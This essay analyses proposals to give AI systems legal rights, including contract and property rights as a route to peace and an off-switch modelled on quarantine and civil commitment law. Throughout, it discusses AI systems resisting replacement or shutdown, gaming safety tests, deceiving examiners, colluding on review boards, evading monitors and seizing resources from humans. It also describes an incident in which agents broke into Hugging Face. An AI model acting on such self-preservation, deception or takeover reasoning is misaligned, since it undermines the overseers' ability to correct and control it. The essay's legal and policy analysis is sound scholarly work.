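To qualify for the rights, a system would need goals it can pursue in the real world and enough strategic sense to anticipate how people will respond. Salib told Filan that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, would not qualify, and neither would a program that predicts how proteins fold. The article proposes granting the rights by the time the first AI becomes moderately powerful, and preferably earlier, as soon as a system can use them to its own benefit.

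That moment will be hard to recognise. The article classes the AI systems of early 2026 as too weak to qualify because people could reliably control them. That classification became less certain in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The threshold also creates a problem for training, since a model gains abilities gradually. Filan pointed out that a developer might have to stop training as soon as the model qualified. Salib said he had not thought about this very much. Filan suggested that the AI might have a right not to be altered but no right to prevent changes to a copy. The developer could then keep training the copy, unless the copy also qualified and refused to take part.

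Salib supports safety testing before release, but he warns that if failing means a system will be switched off or retrained, the test gives it the same reason to fight as ownership does. A developer would therefore want to test early, before the model could plan around the result.

### An AI that is due for replacement

Suppose a legislature has enacted the package, and a qualifying AI agent designs enzymes for a chemical company under a contract that pays $50,000 a month and has 20 months left. The agent has $600,000 in the bank and spends $20,000 a month renting servers from the developer that trained it. The developer now has a better model and wants to use the servers for that model instead.

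Under present law, the developer could delete the agent and keep the money. Under the proposal, taking the money would be a tort, and it seems deleting the agent would be one too. If the court measured the loss by the rest of the contract, the developer would owe $1 million minus $400,000 in server costs, or $600,000.

If the new model would earn the developer an extra $2 million on the same servers, the developer would do best to delete the old model and pay the compensation. The agent can foresee this, so even with a right to compensation it would have much of its original reason to resist. The article mentions only compensation, but the proposal works much better if a court can forbid the deletion, or if damages are so high that no developer would choose to pay them.

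Someone would also have to collect the damages after the agent was gone. Wrongful-death statutes usually give the money to relatives, and an AI has none. A legislature could appoint a guardian or let the agent name an heir, but the article does not address this. The chemical company would have fewer difficulties, because it could sue the developer for deliberately disrupting its contract, which is already a tort.

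The developer's safest course would be to wait until the server lease ends and refuse to renew it, because a landlord does not normally commit a tort by declining a tenant. The agent could move to another provider if it had a right to take its weights, but the article does not settle whether it has that right. If the agent did no further work, its $600,000 would pay for 30 months at the same price, after which it would stop running without anyone having violated its rights.

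The agent might try to prevent its replacement. Salib suggested to Filan that the first advanced AI might promise not to improve itself explosively and, in return, ask people to stop building more capable rivals. He thought this seemed fair, though a developer with a better model ready for release would probably disagree.

### Whether AI systems would keep trading

The peace depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something to offer even if AI systems became better at every task. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. The accountant has what economists call a comparative advantage. An AI short of computer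 chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it valued more.

The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of, because people can live without advanced chips but not without energy. The article concedes that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Filan added that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to live on, and that explaining a job to a human might be more work for a much smarter AI than doing it. Salib agreed that either could happen. He also said that both sides must believe trade might continue indefinitely, because if they can foresee its end, they have a reason to fight now. Filan asked whether it would then be better not to look into how long trade will last.

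Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than conquest. For the second claim, Salib and Goldstein rely partly on the fact that war destroys resources. In their example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, it could expect 76 per cent from a war. A peaceful division would still be possible, but humans would get at most 24 per cent and could be left poor.

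The repeated game also makes peace look more secure than it is. In the model, the payoff from an attack replaces everything the attacker earned from earlier trade. A real AI would keep much of what it had earned, so each day it would weigh an attack only against future trade, and a long record of peaceful trade would give it no additional reason to continue.

The authors reply that humans could use the peaceful years to improve their prospects. The law might stop AI systems from getting better at tasks where people still had an advantage, and AI systems might invest in making human workers more productive. Salib said in the interview that the proposal is not "one weird trick that solves AI risk".

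### Whether AI systems would believe the promise

A legislature can repeal rights that it has granted. Salib and Goldstein answer that contract rights, unlike a right against shutdown, also make humans richer, so humans have less reason to take them away. Foreign companies and immigrants cannot vote in most elections, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property and contracts become worthless. Granting the rights while people could still make AI systems work for nothing would be a believable sign of good intentions, because people would be giving up free labor.

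This is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but individual developers would still be tempted to break the promise, because they gain directly from replacing an AI while the gains from trading with it are spread over many people. Courts would have to hold developers to the bargain, and the nonpersonhood statutes in Idaho and Utah would prevent state courts there from doing so. Such laws also send the opposite signal from the one Salib and Goldstein want to send.

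The promise of rights is also in tension with the assurance that humans would override them in an emergency. If only an AI that attacked people lost its rights, the threat of losing them would deter attacks. But the article treats all AI systems as one player, and frightened people might do the same. A law-abiding AI could then expect to lose its rights because of another system's crime, which would give it a reason to strike first or hide. A rule that each system answers only for its own acts would make the promise more believable, but it would require a way to tell the systems apart. The A-corp proposal that Salib later co-wrote is meant to provide one.

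### Whether wealth would become power

An AI with money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway, so at worst, rights would delay the war and make it harder for humans to win. This would happen only if the AI used its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared humans or needed to trade with them.

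To prevent this, the law could forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalties on how much power the AI stood to gain, because violations would often cause no immediate harm. They also suggest ways to ensure that an AI would still risk harm to itself by attacking, such as an off-switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of AI chips in an emergency.

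The reply depends on the assumption that war would otherwise be almost certain. If developers could keep a system under control for another ten years, giving it money and legal protection now would give up a real advantage. Salib and Goldstein say that weak systems would stay weak even with rights, and that an AI that needed only money to become dangerous was never weak. That makes the claim true by definition, and it doesn't help a legislature decide which kind of system it is dealing with.

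Regulators would also have to enforce the duties against an AI that might be better at hiding assets than they are at finding them. Fines and bans give officials more options than shutdown alone, but officials would still need to be able to stop the system.

### Whether developers would build such systems

Filan suggested that the proposal might in practice pause AI development, since few companies would spend heavily on a system that could leave and work for itself. Salib agreed that a simple version of the law would probably make companies avoid building such systems or move abroad. Companies might also build systems that act less independently. People who want slower AI development might welcome this, but a company that moved abroad would create the same danger there.

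Salib's alternative is to let the AI repay its creator, perhaps with 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors have earned a hundred times their money. He pointed out that OpenAI had attracted plenty of investment despite a cap on returns. That example became weaker when OpenAI replaced the capped structure with ordinary shares in October 2025. The payments would also act as a tax on trade, and Salib acknowledged that even a small tax might lead to war if peace was only just worth keeping.

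The developer's liability would also have to change. Salib argued that a company should not pay for everything done by an AI that the law forbids it to control. The AI would pay most damages itself, over time if necessary, because the law need not let it escape its debts through bankruptcy. The developer could still be liable for careless training. This arrangement is fair to the developer but reduces its incentive to monitor the system after release.

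Some people in the AI industry are sympathetic to AI property rights. Guive Assadi, who wrote an essay in favour of them, is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI companies. Filan (2026) interviewed him about the essay in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, the forum post that warned of conflict over an AI's first request for rights, argues for legal freedom more broadly than Salib and Goldstein do. The practical difference is smaller than it seems, because Salib accepts that an AI could not bargain properly while a company controlled all its time. But Salib and Goldstein judge each right by its effect on human safety, so they can refuse an AI privacy or unlimited copying, and those refusals are harder to defend under a general argument for freedom.

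## Suspending an AI with rights: quarantine and civil commitment as models

Salib and Goldstein leave open who could order the shutdown of an AI that has rights, and how much proof the order would need. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, the lawyer Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon propose answers for the case that most worries Bengio and others, where the law recognises an AI as a natural person. They argue that the state could still lawfully switch the AI off, provided that somebody could switch it on again. They model this on quarantine and civil commitment, in which a court confines someone who is mentally ill and dangerous. Neither requires the person to have committed a crime.

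### From a right to exist to an off-switch

Alexander and Simon suppose that an AI person would have a fundamental right to continued existence, comparable to a human being's right to life. This right would protect the system from permanent deletion and preserve its persistent state and single identity. They leave open whether the system would also have a right to energy.

Suspending an AI system violates none of these protections if its weights and state survive. Processors already pause constantly between steps, so Alexander and Simon describe a suspension as a longer version of that pause. The system loses only its liberty, the freedom to be active in the world, and a government may restrict liberty to protect others.

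The people an AI threatens also have rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states, protects life and security, and governments can breach international law by failing to protect people from killers unconnected to the state. A government facing a murderous AI would therefore have a duty to act. When rights conflict, many courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate, including whether a milder one would work. Suspension would remove the danger while harming the system far less than deletion. Alexander and Simon would treat deletion like the death penalty, as a punishment allowed only after a criminal trial, and perhaps not at all in countries that have abolished executions.

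Some defenders of suspension compare a suspended system to a person in dreamless sleep and say that it loses no future opportunities. That fits a weekend's suspension, but after six years a system would wake with outdated knowledge, no customers, and newer models doing its work. An earlier version of their argument, Future of Citizenship's *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, called suspension "a severe violation of the AI's rights" that public safety could justify. The earlier wording is better for long suspensions. The state may still restrict liberty that severely, but it needs stronger reasons and better evidence than it does for a short suspension.

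The argument also covers fewer dangerous systems than it first seems. Alexander and Simon would probably grant personhood only to an AI that reasons, governs itself, keeps a lasting identity, acts morally and keeps its promises. A system that nobody could align would probably fail this test, so its owner could delete it as property. The hard cases are systems that passed and later became dangerous, or that passed by deceiving their examiners. Alexander and Simon hold that a state cannot take away a natural person's personhood, so mistakenly recognising an AI as a natural person would be difficult to undo.

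### What courts have let states do to people

In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination. Alexander and Simon cite the case for the law of quarantine, although nobody confined Jacobson or vaccinated him by force. The Court reasoned that the Constitution does not leave anyone "wholly free from restraint" in all circumstances, and it gave quarantine as an example, saying that a state could hold even a healthy-looking traveller from an infected ship.

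European law requires more of the government. The European Court of Human Rights' *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005) concerned a man with HIV who had infected a teenager before he knew he had the virus. After he missed appointments with a medical officer, a Swedish court ordered his isolation in a hospital, and judges kept renewing the order for almost seven years. He repeatedly ran away, so he spent only about a year and a half in confinement. The European Court ruled that isolation must be a last resort, used only after the authorities have considered milder measures and found them insufficient. Sweden could not name any milder measures it had considered during those years. The World Health Organization takes a similar view of isolating patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis, according to HHR Guide's *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*.

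Under this test, a government could not suspend an AI person merely because it might be dangerous. The government would first have to consider cutting the system's internet access, taking away its passwords or limiting its computing power. These measures might be enough for a careless system but are less likely to contain one that is good at getting around restrictions.

In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court limited civil commitment by holding that a state may not confine a harmless person who can live safely outside, alone or with the help of willing friends or relatives. Open Oregon's *Legal Limits on Civil Commitment* quotes the Court's warning that "mere public intolerance or animosity" cannot justify taking someone's liberty. The same rule would protect an AI with legal personhood from being suspended merely because it is unpopular.

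In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a state needs "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone indefinitely. The Federalist Society summarises this standard as more than a preponderance of the evidence, the usual test in civil cases, but less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove future danger beyond a reasonable doubt. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article about the ruling, argues that the Court should have required that level of proof anyway.

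The closest precedent for confining an AI because of what it might do is the US Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). Leroy Hendricks, who had repeatedly abused children and was about to leave prison, admitted that he could not "control the urge" when under stress. A Kansas jury found beyond a reasonable doubt that he met the state's definition of a sexually violent predator, and a judge committed him to state custody. The Supreme Court upheld Kansas's commitment law by five votes to four. It accepted that a state may confine dangerous people whom nobody knows how to treat, and compared them to carriers of an incurable contagious disease.

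But the Court also said that danger alone is ordinarily not enough for indefinite commitment. The state must also prove something else, such as a mental abnormality that makes it hard for the person to control dangerous behaviour. This requirement fits an AI with a fault it cannot correct, but it is a poor fit for a system that calmly pursues a harmful plan, the kind safety researchers fear most. The law normally uses arrest and trial to deal with a human who acts this way.

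The extra requirement of a mental disorder has led to the release of people whom doctors still thought dangerous. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that Louisiana could not keep holding a man acquitted by reason of insanity once he was no longer mentally ill, even though doctors would not certify that he was safe. An AI's lawyer would cite that case. Alexander and Simon are too confident in saying that the law puts no substantive obstacle in the way of an off-switch. A legislature could reduce the problem by relying on quarantine law, which does not require a mental disorder, or by defining the required defect in terms that suit machines.

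### Three factors and one dangerous system

Suppose an AI agent with the legal status of a natural person schedules deliveries for a group of hospitals. A state-run monitoring program finds that the agent has collected passwords to a power grid's control systems, which it has no reason to have, and suspends the agent within a minute. The agent's lawyer objects that the agent had no hearing first.

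American courts would probably start with the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which Alexander and Simon call the standard test of how much procedure the government owes. George Eldridge had received disability benefits until officials decided, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he could work. He argued that they owed him a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court disagreed after weighing three factors:

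1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much further safeguards would help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge could have had a hearing afterwards and received back payments if he won. A suspended system is in a similar position, since a court can restore it and perhaps order compensation for lost earnings. Deletion rules out those remedies. No court has applied the test to an AI, so the entries below are inferences.

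| | Pause of up to three days | Suspension for a year | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's interest | Small | Large: its work, relationships and current knowledge | Its existence |
| Risk of a mistake | High, but a prompt hearing can correct it | Lower after a full hearing | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| The government's interest | Very strong, since the system might escape during a delay | Strong while the danger lasts | Weak if the system is already securely suspended |
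| Procedure probably required | A hearing soon afterwards | Clear and convincing evidence, then regular review | A criminal trial |

US law already allows emergency action before a hearing in some cases. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop mining that posed an imminent danger, with a hearing afterwards. Many states let doctors or police hold someone in a psychiatric emergency briefly, often for 72 hours, before a judge is involved. So the hospital agent's objection to the initial pause should fail, which answers much of the worry that litigation would keep a dangerous system running.

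At the hearing, the state would have to explain why the agent had the passwords. The agent's lawyer might show that a hospital engineer had stored them in the wrong folder and that the agent had copied the whole folder. In that case the judge should order a restart. If the logs showed that the agent had searched for the passwords and hidden them, a longer suspension would be easy to defend. The judge would also need to hear from the hospitals, because patients may depend on the deliveries.

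The result could be different if the developer had suspended the agent on its own initiative. Due process binds governments, so the agent would have to bring a private claim, most likely for false imprisonment. An owner today can switch off an AI without legal justification, but the developer of an AI person would need a defence such as necessity. A law that recognised AI persons should therefore also allow developers and hosting companies to suspend an AI person in an emergency and require them to notify a court at once.

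### Automatic quarantine and a mixed board

Alexander and Simon propose that a specialised AI without legal personhood watch for signs of danger and temporarily disable any AI person that meets published risk criteria. Their example is Scientist AI, which Bengio's organisation LawZero is developing to make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. AI persons would also have to report dangerous goals they notice in themselves.

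A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the system or keep it suspended. Every AI person could choose a human or another AI in advance to represent it while it was switched off, and the government would keep a register of these agents. If the system had not chosen an agent, the reviewing committee would appoint one. The system could challenge the decision, and reviews would follow at set intervals. At each review, the government might have to justify the suspension again and show that no new technique could correct the fault without harming the system's autonomy. Alexander and Simon would also let some quarantined systems run in a virtual world if the risk of escape was low.

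If an AI person had already caused serious harm, a criminal trial with a higher standard of proof would follow the quarantine. Punishments could include permanent alteration and, in some jurisdictions, deletion.

A suspended system needs a guardian, and the registered agent would fill that role. The committee that decides on the suspension should not also choose the agent, because it might choose someone who rarely argues. Alexander and Simon's proposal allows the committee to do both. A court could appoint the agent instead, and the government could pay for it.

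Suppose there are 10,000 AI persons and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would suspend about ten dangerous systems and a hundred harmless ones. Each flagged system would have only a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous, which may justify a pause but falls far short of clear and convincing evidence. If a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, also flagged the system, that chance would rise to about 91 per cent. Independence is hard to achieve, though, when both tests examine the same weights.

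Alexander and Simon admit that prediction may be the most controversial part of their plan. They mention three precedents: the COMPAS scores that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, no-fly lists, and a Chicago list of people at risk of involvement in violence. These show that governments have acted on such predictions, but not that the predictions were good. Chicago's police abandoned their list in 2019.

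In Enhorn's case, one psychiatrist said that people could only guess whether he would infect anyone else, and that his conduct while free was the best evidence. Investigators might be able to predict an AI's behaviour better than a human's, because they could run a saved copy through thousands of test situations. But the copy may behave well because it recognises a test. The tests might also violate the copy's rights if it counted as a person.

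A dangerous system may be persuasive enough to sway the review board when it argues for its release at a hearing. AI members of the board might also share its weights or aims, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that collusion between AI systems is a real risk. The board could exclude close relatives of the system, keep a human majority, and hear from the system's agent instead of restarting the system. But hearing only from the agent limits the system's chance to be heard "in a meaningful manner", which *Mathews* requires. The agent could at least submit the system's saved messages and logs.

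The monitor also needs protection, because anyone who took control of it could switch off every AI person in the country, including those that run essential services. Longer suspensions should therefore require a human decision, and a separate team should be able to override the monitor.

### Retraining as compulsory treatment

Alexander and Simon compare retraining a quarantined system to court-ordered psychiatric treatment. They want judges to examine such retraining with the greatest care, but they do not discuss the two leading American cases on compulsory medication.

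In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court let a prison give antipsychotic drugs to a seriously ill inmate against his will if he was dangerous to himself or others and the treatment was in his medical interest. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official could make the decision without a judge, as long as none of them was treating him at the time. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the government wanted to medicate a dentist accused of fraud so that he could stand trial. The Court set stricter conditions for medicating a defendant for that purpose. An important public interest must be at stake, the drugs must be likely to work without making the trial unfair, there must be no method available that is less intrusive, and the treatment must be medically appropriate.

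Under the reasoning in *Harper*, an independent panel might approve retraining the hospital agent if the agent was dangerous and would also benefit from the change. Retraining could well be in its interest if the alternative was years of suspension. But the developer might also use the retraining to make the agent cheaper to run or less inclined to refuse work, so the panel would have to limit the retraining to correcting the fault. The panel should also exclude the developer's staff, just as the prison's panel excluded the people treating the inmate.

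Retraining an AI is only partly like medicating a patient. A drug's main effects usually fade when the patient stops taking it, whereas retraining lasts until somebody restores the old weights. Keeping those weights would make the change reversible, but a court might then have to decide whether the older version was a separate person in suspension. Alexander and Simon's right to continued existence also protects the integrity of a system's identity, so extensive retraining could violate a right that suspension leaves intact. They suggest that education may differ from brainwashing but do not explain how. If a system said it would rather stay suspended than change, then under their theory, a court would have a good reason to respect that choice, at least for a time.

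Retraining before a criminal trial would be especially hard to justify. The Court in *Sell* worried that drugs might interfere with a defendant's ability to follow the trial or talk to a lawyer. Retraining could change what the defendant remembers and believes, and the prosecution would be the party requesting it. A court should postpone retraining until after the verdict and preserve the system's original state as evidence.

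### Monitoring and the right to privacy

Automatic quarantine depends on monitoring AI persons before they have done anything wrong. Alexander and Simon mention in a footnote that an AI person might have a right to privacy that conflicts with continuous inspection of its internal computations, but they leave the subject for later work. This is a serious gap because a successful privacy claim could stop the monitoring.

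In the United States, police usually need a warrant to search a home, and to get one they must give a judge specific reasons for suspicion. Courts accept some searches without suspicion, such as searches of people on parole and of businesses in closely regulated trades. An AI person with no criminal record is not like a parolee, but one that works in a power station or a laboratory is more like a regulated business, and inspection could be a condition of the job. Neither comparison justifies constantly reading the internal states of every AI person.

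In 2005, the Supreme Court held that police may walk a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop, because the dog reveals only the presence of illegal drugs. A monitor might similarly examine all of a model's internal workings but report only certain signs of danger, such as a plan to steal passwords. Current methods of interpreting a model are not that precise, and reading a mind is much more intrusive than sniffing a car. Such a monitor would still be better than giving officials full access, and a court could require them to destroy any irrelevant information.

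The duty to report one's own dangerous goals may conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Alexander and Simon list this protection among the traditional elements of due process, yet they also raise the possibility of punishing AI persons who fail to report themselves and then cause harm. In *Allen v. Illinois* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the protection did not apply to a proceeding to commit a sexually dangerous person, because the proceeding was civil. A legislature could likewise let the state use an AI's report to suspend it but not to convict it, which would also give the AI less reason to withhold a report.

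Natural persons have a right to privacy, which complicates monitoring an AI with that status. Alexander and Simon derive part of the right to continued existence from privacy, but they do not explain how far the right to privacy extends. Until they do, their claim to have reconciled a natural person's rights with human safety applies to suspension but not to monitoring.

### Copies and storage

Alexander and Simon's requirement of a lasting identity would exclude today's chatbots, because many short-lived instances share one set of weights. The requirement does not prevent a system from copying itself after the state has recognised it. Suppose the hospital agent has 5,000 copies, each with its own memories and customers. If the fault is in the weights, all the copies may have it.

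Human law generally avoids confining a group because of one member's conduct, but quarantine can cover everyone exposed to a disease. In 1900 a federal court struck down a quarantine of San Francisco's Chinatown because officials had applied it only to Chinese residents. Copies of an AI share weights, which is a much better reason for group treatment than shared ancestry, and often a better one than sharing a ship with a sick passenger. The state could suspend all the copies at once and hold a single hearing about the common fault. Copies whose later training had corrected the fault could then ask for separate hearings.

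Storing the weights should not be a great burden. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which costs $480 a year at $20 per terabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage. Copies with the same weights need only one stored set, plus their separate memories. Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights as evidence that a company can afford this. Security, lawyers, repeated reviews and research into a cure would cost far more than storage. A robot whose identity depended on its body would need physical storage as well. The law would also have to name someone to take over if the company holding the weights went bankrupt.

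Alexander and Simon say that a suspended system poses no risk to others. The system can't do harm by itself, but a thief could copy the weights, an employee could restart it, and a future government might want it as a weapon. Stored smallpox virus poses similar risks. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the official stocks, and governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy them. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials in a storage room near Washington. Splitting the decryption key for the weights among several institutions would reduce the risk from a suspended AI but not eliminate it.

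If the state can store the system securely, deletion adds little safety, and Alexander and Simon's argument against it is strong. If thieves had already broken into two storage sites and the system could help them kill thousands of people, a court might conclude that nothing short of deletion was adequate. Officials might also have to destroy a system that was attacking people and could not be suspended in time. The law allows deadly force against a person who poses an immediate threat to life, so even a right to continued existence would not rule this out.

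### The record with human detainees

The human cases strongly support the claim that a state could suspend an AI person, but they give less assurance that the suspension would end. Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. American law does not prevent confinement from becoming permanent, because *Hendricks* allows a state to keep renewing it, even when no treatment exists, as long as the state proves each year that the person is still dangerous.

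Kenneth Donaldson spent nearly 15 years in a Florida mental hospital. Nobody showed that he had ever been dangerous, and he had supported himself for about 14 years before his commitment. He repeatedly asked to be released. A halfway house offered to take him in, and a college friend offered four times, but the hospital's superintendent refused. Donaldson left soon after the superintendent retired and quickly found a responsible job in hotel administration. Florida had no judicial procedure that let a patient who was still legally incompetent win release by showing he was harmless.

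Regular review would have helped Donaldson, but it does not always work. Swedish judges reviewed Enhorn's isolation every six months and kept extending it, although there was no evidence that he had infected anybody since the first order. In 2015, a federal judge found that Minnesota's programme for sex offenders, which then held more than 700 people, had not fully discharged anyone in about twenty years. The judge ruled the programme unconstitutional, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2017.

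Officials have reason to be cautious, because they will be blamed if they release someone who then kills, but few people will notice if they keep a harmless person locked up. The temptation to prolong confinement would be greater with suspended AI persons, who would be silent, cheap to store and frightening to many voters. An automatic release date would counter it, but it could restart a dangerous system because an agency had missed a deadline. A better rule might be to move the system after a fixed time into a secure virtual environment, where its agent could gather new evidence, unless the state proved that even this was unsafe.

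States have also stretched their powers over public health. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson*, which had upheld a five-dollar fine, to let Virginia permanently sterilise a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. An off-switch law should therefore state that the power to suspend does not include a power to retrain or delete.

This history also weakens Alexander and Simon's argument that a credible promise of reversible, time-limited suspension would make capable systems more willing to accept an off-switch, because they would lose less by being switched off. A system that had read about Donaldson and Minnesota might well doubt the promise. The courts' readiness to uphold long confinement makes it easier for a government to suspend an AI person, but it also gives the AI a reason to resist. A government that wanted cooperation would have to build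 a better record, starting with holding prompt hearings and restarting systems it had suspended by mistake.
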